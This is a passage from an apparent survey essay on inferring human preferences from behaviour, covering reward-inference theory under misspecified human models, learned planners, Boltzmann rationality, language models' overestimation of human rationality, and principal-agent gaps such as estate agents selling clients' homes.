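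In Giles and Chan's simulations on a small grid, a demonstrator who was still learning revealed more about the reward function than a fixed one when choices were noisy, but less when they were precise. But the observer has to know that the demonstrator is learning. When it wrongly treated a learning demonstrator as fixed, the probability it gave to the true reward function after 181 demonstrations was barely above the 4% it had started with. Mistakes about how the demonstrator learns were usually less harmful. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them, although the study did not test any real learners.

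Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can learn from two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner. Its average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer that assumes the learner's latest action is the best one will do almost as well as the learner.

An observer can't learn the values of the actions that the demonstrator doesn't choose. Suppose a clerk books airline A every time. The clerk has no regret if A is worth 1 and the other airlines are worth 0, or if all the airlines are equally good. No observer can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case its estimates of the values never improve. If A stops flying, the observer won't know which of the other airlines to recommend.

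The second kind of learner gradually finds out the true values and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. As with the clerk's occasional bookings of B, the frequency of each choice then shows its value:

r(a) − average r = (ln p(a) − average ln p) / β

Here p(a) is the share of choices that went to a, and each average is over all available actions. Suppose β is 1 and the clerk books airlines A, B and C on 70%, 20% and 10% of trips. Then A is worth 1.25 more than B, and B is worth 0.69 more than C. Early bookings distort the shares, but the distortion shrinks as bookings accumulate. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's average error tends to zero, as the learner's does.

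Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two of the six combinations open:

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Learner converging to the Boltzmann rule |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured to be possible |
| The choice probabilities that the true values imply | Impossible in general | Conjectured to be possible |
| The values of all actions | Impossible in general | Possible, apart from a constant |

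Recovering all the values has been proved possible, while finding the best action is only conjectured to be. The proved guarantee, however, applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it weakens when some actions are rare. The conjectured bounds have no such limits. Under them, the observer's total error in the choice probabilities would grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, both for a single repeated choice and for sequences of states. Proving these bounds would also settle whether the best action can be found.

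Neither kind of learner has the planning limits that Zhi-Xuan and Jacob and their colleagues describe, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with those limits to future work. A clerk who never opens page two never learns what the flights there are worth, so the Boltzmann guarantee doesn't apply. If the best flight is on that page, the no-regret guarantee doesn't apply either.

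## How far a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred goals

No designer will ever have an exact model of the clerk. Models of habit, false belief and limited planning can come closer than the Boltzmann rule, but they will still be wrong in places. Designers therefore need to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support opposite answers.

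### Good predictions from the wrong goal

In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works and loses 1 point, or relaxes. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the work on day one or never, but Alice does it on day nine.

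Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two models. The first assumed that she chooses optimally apart from some random noise, and the second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After she had relaxed for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that Alice didn't think the paper worth writing. The second model never did. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the nine days only as very noisy behaviour, which reveals little about R. An assistant that acted on the first model's estimate on day six might have removed the paper from her calendar.

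Checking predictions doesn't reliably catch such errors. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but slight errors in how it represents the person's planning might make it wrong on more than one day. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong reward function. Day 100 may also be missing from the data. For example, an online service can record a student reading course notes every evening, but it probably won't record the exam or the job that follows.

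One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this. The way a person studies may show that they are working towards a goal, and an observer that understood that goal would predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but note that language researchers wrongly expected models with grammatical structure to predict the next word better than models that treated text as a plain sequence. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

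### Options the person never had

An observer can be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who seems to like high prices and flashy packaging but hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger pack of peanuts.

In the worst case, the observer infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a clerk who wants low fares sees only two flights, at $400 and $500, and books the one at $400. If the observer thinks the clerk was choosing among flights at $100, $200, $300 and $400, the clerk seems to have picked the most expensive. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, regret was highest for mismatches of this type, where the person lacks the best option and the actual and assumed sets of options each contain some that the other doesn't.

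Most mismatches did less harm. In simulations where demonstrators crossed grids containing patches of lava, with choice sets drawn at random, the median regret was zero for every type of mismatch. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either of two choice sets and each set is equally likely to be the real one, because overestimates and underestimates of the person's options then cancel out.

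Real mismatches are often systematic, and then the resulting errors don't cancel out. For example, a clerk who never opens page two always chooses from fewer options than the observer assumes. Freedman and colleagues tested one such bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, while the observer thinks the person also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. That one extra route led to a regret of 0.666, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

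### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational demonstrator can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias. They simulated eight departures from rational planning, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random problems with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight biases were more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, were less informative.

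A rational person's behaviour can reveal less about their goals than a short-sighted person's, because a rational person may act the same way whatever their goals are. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer gained about half of the available information about the short-sighted drivers' reward functions and almost none about the other drivers'.

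Chan and colleagues found that an observer did much worse when it wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule for people with other biases. Its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann observer infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

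The model of these simulated people didn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, an observer given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann rule. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a fixed horizon for heavy discounting, was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless in principle. Let f be the model that the observer assumes, g the process that really produces the behaviour, and R* the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R′ for which

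f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would lead to a reward function equivalent to R* if f were true, and that f can account for any behaviour g produces.

An observer that assumes optimal choice makes no allowance for error and treats every action the person ever takes as one of the best. If the clerk books airline A nine times and airline B once, the observer concludes that the airlines are equally good. Any departure from optimal choice changes which actions appear in the record, and therefore which actions the observer considers best.

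The Boltzmann model is much more robust. Skalse and Abate prove that it identifies the right optimal policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, even if the mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. For example, a clerk who books the better airline on 60% of trips, no matter how much better it is, violates the Boltzmann rule, but the observer will still pick the right airline. The observer can recover the full ranking of policies only if the formula is right except for β. A wrong β does no harm because it scales all the values by the same factor. The maximum entropy model is more robust than the first model but less robust than the Boltzmann model.

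This result covers random slips better than biases. A clerk with a strong habit, or one who never opens page two, may take the wrong action most of the time, and then the guarantee does not apply.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

The guarantee also requires the observer to have the right discount factor and transition function. In a small example, the clerk is always in one of two states, page one or page two. On page one, the clerk can book a flight, which is worth 0, or open page two, which is worth a. On page two, the clerk books a flight, which is worth b, and the next trip starts on page one again. Opening page two is worthwhile when a + γb is above 0, where γ is the discount factor.

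Suppose the clerk's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.89. Here are two reward functions the observer might consider:

| Reward function | Opening page two (a) | Booking there (b) | a + γb at 0.89 | a + γb at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small effort, then a better flight | −1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| A huge pleasure, then a huge loss | 889 | −997 | 1.67 | −8.30 |

At the assumed discount factor of 0.89, both candidate goals predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can separate them. At the clerk's real discount factor, they predict different choices about whether to open page two. If the model had used the correct discount factor, any such ambiguity would have been harmless in this setting.

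In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to lead to nearly correct policies, as they had supposed in 2023 that it would. On their scale, a distance of 1 means that two reward functions rank policies in opposite order, and 0.5 is the distance between a reward function with real preferences and one that is indifferent between all policies. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one in any setting where actions affect what happens next.

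The same holds for the transition function. If one outcome has a reward of 1,000 and the alternative has a reward of −1,000, an observer that gives the first outcome a probability of 0.50 calculates an expected reward of 0. If the true probability is 0.51, the expected reward is 20.

These examples need very large rewards that almost cancel, and the rewards must be larger the closer the observer's estimate is to the true discount factor. The harm also depends on how people use the inferred goals. Software that planned with a discount factor of 0.89 in the same office would still open page two, because it would repeat the error it made when learning. But it would go wrong if someone corrected the discount factor or the booking site changed.

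A small error in the observed policy can be worse still. Suppose the clerk books A on 50.1% of trips, and the observer estimates 49.9% from a limited sample. The two policies are almost identical, but they imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, as it does under the Boltzmann rule, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be arbitrarily close to 1, however small the error in the policy. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because large rewards can nearly cancel out and leave a tiny net preference.

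How much this matters depends on why the clerk's choices are so evenly split. If the clerk barely cares which airline it is, getting the preference backwards does little harm. The distance is large only because it compares rankings and ignores the strength of preferences. The mistake would be serious if the clerk cares a great deal but books carelessly.

### When a better model guarantees a better answer

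*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, although it too began with a worst case. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1 and usually chooses points near their ideal, which is close to 0. The person also greatly overrates a tiny range of settings next to 1. An observer who doesn't account for this sees a single choice, at 1, and infers an ideal near 1. The range can be so small that the observer's model is almost exactly right about the person's overall behaviour, yet the inferred ideal is at the opposite end of the dial from the true one.

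Hong and colleagues prove that such a bias is possible for any set of observations when actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice because the bias would have to occur at exactly the recorded actions.

They then prove that the error has a limit under two assumptions. One is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these assumptions,

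average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c reflects how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

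They also prove that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but this limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula allows D to reach 3.6. At that value, a model could give less than a 3% chance to something the person always does.

The experiments were more encouraging than that figure. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged what their actions would do or were still learning, and the reward error stayed small whenever D was small. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a policy to imitate them, and gave the observer a series of models of the player, ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. The observer inferred where the player was trying to land more accurately as the model got closer to the human policy.

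In each experiment the observer had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. The models of the human players also improved by moving straight towards the correct model, but a designer who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure of moving it in that direction.

### Why both sets of results are true

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions.

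| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions the observer considers | Any, unless designers restrict them | A family in which one member fits the data best |
| Meaning of a small error | The inferred function ranks policies almost as the true one does | The inferred parameters are close to the true ones |
| What the guarantee covers | Every possible true reward function | The average over datasets from one person |
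| How behaviour depends on reward | Almost any way | Log-concave |

An error in the inferred rewards can be small by one measure and large by another. Rewards of 0.001 for A and 0 for B are very close to 0 for A and 0.001 for B, but they lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate also object that real data rarely determine a unique reward function and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues accept that uniqueness is a strong assumption, and say they made it to separate the effect of a wrong model from that of ambiguity.

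The range of reward functions the observer considers probably matters most. In the page-two example, suppose the designers fix the cost of opening page two at 1 point, so the observer has to infer only the value of the flight there. If the clerk follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and the true value is 3, an observer that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers a value of 3.02. The same mistake that allowed a complete reversal now causes an error of less than 1%. Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct bias is often good enough also comes from problems with a short list of possible reward functions.

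Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the set must still include the true one. Suppose the clerk doesn't mind opening page two, so the true penalty for opening it is 0. The observer then infers that the flight on that page is worth 4.14 instead of 3. Correcting the discount factor would only lower this to 4.11, because nearly all of the error comes from assuming that the clerk dislikes opening page two.

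## Learning the demonstrator's decision process from data

Designers wrote all the demonstrator models described so far by hand, and if they assume the wrong bias, the observer can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but an observer built to look for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested using a neural network to learn the planner from the demonstrator's behaviour instead.

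### A neural network as the planner

The network takes a description of the setting and a reward function, and produces a policy. It is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in the reward function or in the network's internal weights would change the policy. The observer can then improve the fit to the demonstrator's behaviour in small steps, in either of two ways:

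- keep the reward functions fixed and adjust the network's weights, which teaches the network how the demonstrator plans
- keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward function, which infers what the demonstrator wants

Adjusting both the planner and the reward function from a random start is subject to the impossibility theorem, because many combinations of the two fit the observed behaviour equally well. When Shah and colleagues tried it, acting on the inferred rewards earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum possible reward, about what one would expect from a reward function picked at random.

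To avoid this, they assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar settings, so they can use one network for all of them. A reversed planner would also satisfy this assumption, so they add one of two further assumptions.

In one version, the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in the rest. The known rewards rule out a reversed planner, which would fit the behaviour only if those rewards had the opposite sign. For example, the manager could ask the clerk to find the cheapest flight on certain trips. If the clerk keeps missing cheaper flights on page two, the software learns to treat the same omission on other trips as weak evidence of a preference. This works only if the clerk searches the same way when nobody has set the goal.

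The other version does not require known rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then uses it to estimate the rewards. Next, it adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour. Because the network starts near optimal planning, it is unlikely to become a reversed planner. In a podcast interview with Shah, Daniel Filan pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental choices, such as how long training runs. Shah replied that this was the first approach he had thought of.

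### What learning the planner gained and lost

Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally. The others were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that misjudged where their moves would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function.

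| Planner used by the observer | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assuming near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

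Among the networks, the two that learned the planner did best on average. Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected.

A designer who is willing to assume a planner can use an exact algorithm instead of a network. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98%, against 87% for the network trained on known rewards. It also beat both learned planners for each of the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it didn't account for their biases. In these cases, the network's approximations lowered the score by more than learning the bias raised it. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner will be practical only when such networks plan more accurately.

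With noisy demonstrators, the exact algorithm did badly because it treated every mistake as a deliberate choice. This result is a weak argument for learned planners, since designers could build the Boltzmann rule into an exact algorithm. Shah told Filan he would expect such an algorithm to beat the network trained to follow that rule.

The scoring also penalised mistakes about bias only lightly. Shah told Filan that a high score depended mostly on finding the best square on the grid, and a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is. Mistaking a bias for a preference would probably do more harm in a task with many competing considerations. Shah has since become less interested in the approach, and said he was "not at all convinced" that it would matter for aligning very advanced AI.

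### Errors that repeat

Another way to improve on the Boltzmann rule is to change what it treats as random. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person has taken A four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann rule still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

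Laidlaw and Dragan assume that people draw a whole policy and stick to it:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the average total discounted reward that policy π earns. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person with a slightly bad policy will keep making the same mistake. Another parameter, α, controls how consistent the observer expects people to be. Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and they are equally good. With α at 0.2, the value in most of Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, seeing the person take A once raises the predicted chance of A from 50% to 86%. Seeing it four times raises the chance to 95%, whereas under the Boltzmann rule it would stay at 50%.

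There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network to turn random numbers into policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another. Training it requires the reward function but no human data.

They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which was trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, although the new model used only the earlier moves of the game it was predicting, which lasted about three minutes. Much of its accuracy came from predicting when players would stand still, which they did most of the time. With those moments excluded, the Boltzmann rule did better, but the new model was still more accurate.

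In all these tests the observer knew the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the goal is known is unlikely to infer an unknown goal. They expect their own model to do better at this, but leave testing it to later work.

The model would at least give repeated choices less weight. When the clerk booked A out of habit, an observer using the Boltzmann rule inferred a stronger preference as the bookings accumulated. If the clerk has settled on one policy, later bookings add little evidence, and the observer should stay unsure. This caution is useful if the clerk has a habit, but it slows the observer down if the clerk really prefers A. The model still assumes that people usually do nearly as well as they could, so it would work badly for a clerk whose usual policy is very poor.

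### A separate beta for each kind of evidence

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann rule and learns only β. Researchers have often set β to 1 or another fixed number for every kind of evidence. But someone who steers a robot clumsily may still be good at saying which of two attempts was better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and occasions when a person stops the robot. They give people a known goal, ask for feedback based on it, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable.

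This can separate β from the strength of a preference, which the clerk's ordinary bookings couldn't do. Suppose the manager asks for the cheaper of two flights, the difference is always $20, and the clerk picks it nine times in ten. Then β is ln 9 / 20, or about 0.11 per dollar. If the clerk is equally careful on ordinary trips, booking A nine times in ten at equal fares means A is worth $20 more to the clerk than B.

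In simulations on small grids, Ghosal and colleagues used 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and five more to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated person was very noisy, estimating β worked much better than setting it to 1, and about as well as knowing its true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is really worth 2 points more than B and the clerk books B once by mistake. Under the true reward function, that booking has a probability of 12% if β is 1 but only 0.005% if β is 5, so with the higher value a single mistake almost rules out the true function. An observer that sets β too low is less confident than it could be, but it doesn't rule out the true function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

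They also tested people with systematic biases. A fitted β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to focus on the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help with over-optimism, because the best-fitting β varied with the person's goal, so an estimate from one goal worked poorly for another. Even where it helped, an observer that knew the actual bias often did much better.

A good fit also did not guarantee that the inferred reward function was correct. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann rule with a fitted β matched the behaviour closely, but about equally well under many different reward functions.

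Ghosal and colleagues tried the method on only seven people. The participants gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, and fitting β improved what the observer learned from them. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could use the fitted β to predict when demonstrations would be unreliable.

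A single β may be too crude even for one kind of evidence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted separate βs to people's choices between gambles and found that people chose far less consistently when facing losses than gains. Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes letting β vary with the situation. However, the more freely β varies, the more easily an observer can explain away any choice as carelessness.

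### A general predictor of human choices

Researchers can train a model on the choices of many people instead of learning one person's planner. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Centaur to predict each response from the instructions and the participant's earlier responses.

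They then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the responses people made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some tasks it had not been trained on. In a three-option learning task, it scored 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model fitted to a two-option task.

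Psychologists disagree about what this achievement means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, that it proposes no mechanism, and that a model like it could fit any data with regular patterns, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's responses can't show that the underlying process is human, since a system that thinks and one that doesn't could give the same answers.

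Someone who only wants predictions could ignore these objections, but they matter for inferring preferences because Centaur, unlike Shah and colleagues' network, has no separate component for a reward function. It turns a description of a situation into a probability for each response, and nothing in that calculation is labelled as what the person wants. The training data don't supply the label either. In many of the experiments, such as those in which people try to win points, the researchers chose the goal. Binz and colleagues also note that the participants came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that the data contain little information about individual differences.

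An observer could get around the missing reward function by adding possible goals to the description. The observer would use the model to predict how someone with each goal would act, and favour the goals whose predictions best match the recorded choices. The inferred goals would then depend on how rationally people pursue their goals in the model's predictions.

### Language models expect people to be too rational

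Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, measured this expectation using 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles, with records of what people chose. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They asked language models to predict a participant's choice and compared the predictions with the simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff.

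When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the actual choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but generally no more accurate, and sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices.

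A second test ran in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It gave the models 47 choices between bundles of sweets, and they judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to what a model of a rational chooser implies. People also overestimate how rational others are, so a language model can seem to understand human behaviour while sharing that mistake.

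If people generally read too much intention into one another's choices, human judgement is a weaker standard for testing observers, because an observer that agrees with people may be repeating their error. Evans and colleagues, for example, used this standard when they checked their model of temptation against what human judges inferred.

Somewhat newer models still overestimate human rationality in a different test. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which players pick a number and try to come closest to a set fraction of the average. In the usual version, with a fraction below one, perfectly rational players would all pick zero, but real people pick higher numbers. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they played "too smart", whether their opponents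 were first-year students or experienced scientists. The models in the published study included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

Studies from 2026 mostly examine the choices models make themselves, rather than their predictions of people's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' choices are consistent with maximising utility, though context shifts them predictably, and that their sensitivity to price is more stable than people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

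Telling a model to expect bias can cause the opposite error. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families that were instructed to behave like people. The models reproduced a human preference for the status quo, but about a third of the biases they showed did not appear in the human experiments. An observer that attributed such extra biases to people would dismiss real preferences as mistakes. It is not known whether the strongest current models would still overestimate people's rationality on Liu and colleagues' gambles.

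### What a perfect predictor would add

Suppose a later version of Centaur could predict the clerk's choice in any situation. Software could then use it to test, without real experiments, what the clerk would do if B were on page one, if the air miles scheme closed, or if the clerk had an hour to compare fares. A perfect predictor would also remove the sampling errors that can reverse an inferred preference when someone's choices are almost evenly split.

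However, Christiano's easy goal inference problem already assumes a predictor like this, and somebody would still have to decide which of the predicted choices to trust. The clerk might book A in a hurry, B after comparing fares for an hour, and A again after talking to a colleague who always flies with A. We could predict all three choices perfectly and still not know whether the last was a lapse into following others or a response to something useful the colleague said about the airline.

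A good predictor can still help researchers write better models of the planner. Binz and colleagues showed this in an experiment where people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model suggested the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule that weighed both considerations together predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

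The revised rule is easy to read, and a designer could build it directly into an observer. But a shopper who lets one expert outweigh two others may be overestimating that expert, or may care most about the qualities that expert looks for. The rule predicts the same purchase either way, though the shopper would want an assistant to choose differently only if they were overestimating the expert.

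## Demonstrators who act for someone else

Even from a perfect model of the clerk's habits, beliefs and tastes, the booking software could not infer which of the clerk's reasons the manager shares.

### From the clerk's value to the manager's

When one person chooses for another, we can split the value that the demonstrator places on an option a into three parts:

D(a) = P(a) + b(a) − e(a)

P(a) is the value of option a to the principal, b(a) is any private benefit to the demonstrator, and e(a) is the effort it requires from the demonstrator. If b and e are the same for every option, they don't affect the choice, and the demonstrator prefers whatever is best for the principal.

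The clerk booked airline A on nine trips in ten, so with β at 1, A is worth about 2.2 more than B to the clerk. Suppose both airlines take the same effort to book and the air miles on A are worth 3.0 to the clerk. Then

2.2 = manager's gap + 3.0

and the manager's gap is −0.8. The manager prefers B, which the clerk passes over nine times out of ten. If B is also on page two, and opening that page costs the clerk 0.5, the manager's preference for B is stronger still, at 1.3.

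An observer can't infer the figure of 3.0 from the bookings. If the miles were worth nothing to the clerk, the manager's gap would be 2.2, and if they were worth 2.2, the manager would be indifferent between the airlines. The clerk would make the same bookings in all these cases.

Better inference about the clerk can't correct this, because 2.2 is already correct for the clerk. Software that acts on it always books A, which leaves the manager 0.8 worse off per trip. The average loss would be 0.72 if the software simply imitated the clerk and 0.40 if it tossed a coin.

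The formula also assumes that the clerk cares about the manager's interests as much as the manager does. If the clerk gives them half that weight, the manager's gap becomes −1.6. If the clerk gives them no weight, the bookings contain no information about the manager's taste.

The observer could learn more from a change that affects the clerk's private benefit but not the manager's interests. If A closed its air miles scheme, the clerk's gap would fall from 2.2 to −0.8, and A's share of the bookings would fall from 90% to about 31%. An observer that knew about the closure could use this fall to work out what the miles had been worth to the clerk. But a clerk with a strong habit would keep booking A for a while, and the observer would then underestimate the value of the miles.

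### Estate agents and doctors

Economists have measured the gap between demonstrator and principal by comparing how people act for themselves and for others. An estate agent who sells their own house is both demonstrator and principal, and keeps the whole gain from a higher price. When the same agent sells a client's house, most of that gain goes to the client. The agent has the same skill, local knowledge and habits in both cases, so a difference in how they handle the two sales mostly reflects their private interests.

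Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared sales of real estate agents' own homes with sales of their clients' homes. They used records of about 98,000 homes in suburban Chicago, roughly 3,300 of them owned by agents. After adjusting for recorded differences such as location and condition, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

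According to the NBER paper *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the selling agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price. Selling a $300,000 house for 3.7% more would bring in an extra $11,100, but the agent would receive only $167 of it for another week and a half of work. It can therefore be rational for the agent to advise the client to take an earlier, lower offer.

The seller, as the client, makes the final decision, so sales records look like the seller's own choices. An observer that treated sellers as the demonstrators would infer that they care more about speed and less about price than they do.

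Levitt and Syverson compared agents as a group with clients as a group, rather than following the same agents through sales of their own houses and their clients' houses. Agents may own houses that are better in ways missing from the records, or they may be in less of a hurry to move. But the differences were larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which patience alone would not explain.

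Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, studied childbirth, where the obstetrician advises and the patient is the principal. They compared mothers who were physicians with similar mothers who were not. Obstetricians had comparable private interests in both groups, but the physician mothers knew enough to question their advice. The physician mothers were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, and only about a quarter of this difference came from their choice of hospital or obstetrician. They also had better health outcomes.

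Johnson and Rehavi found that obstetricians' financial incentives had a large effect on caesarean rates among other mothers but little effect among mothers who were doctors. This suggests that doctors don't have fewer caesareans only because they are less willing to have surgery. A system that learned from ordinary birth records when to recommend a caesarean would therefore base its recommendations partly on how hospitals and obstetricians are paid.

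These comparisons work only if the two groups of principals want roughly the same thing. Nearly all sellers want a higher price, so an agent's own sale is a good guide to what a client would want. The clerk's own holiday bookings would be a poor guide to the manager's taste in airlines, because the two may like different ones. Business trips on which the miles go to the manager would be more useful, provided the manager's liking for A doesn't depend on the miles.

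### Meta's recording of its employees

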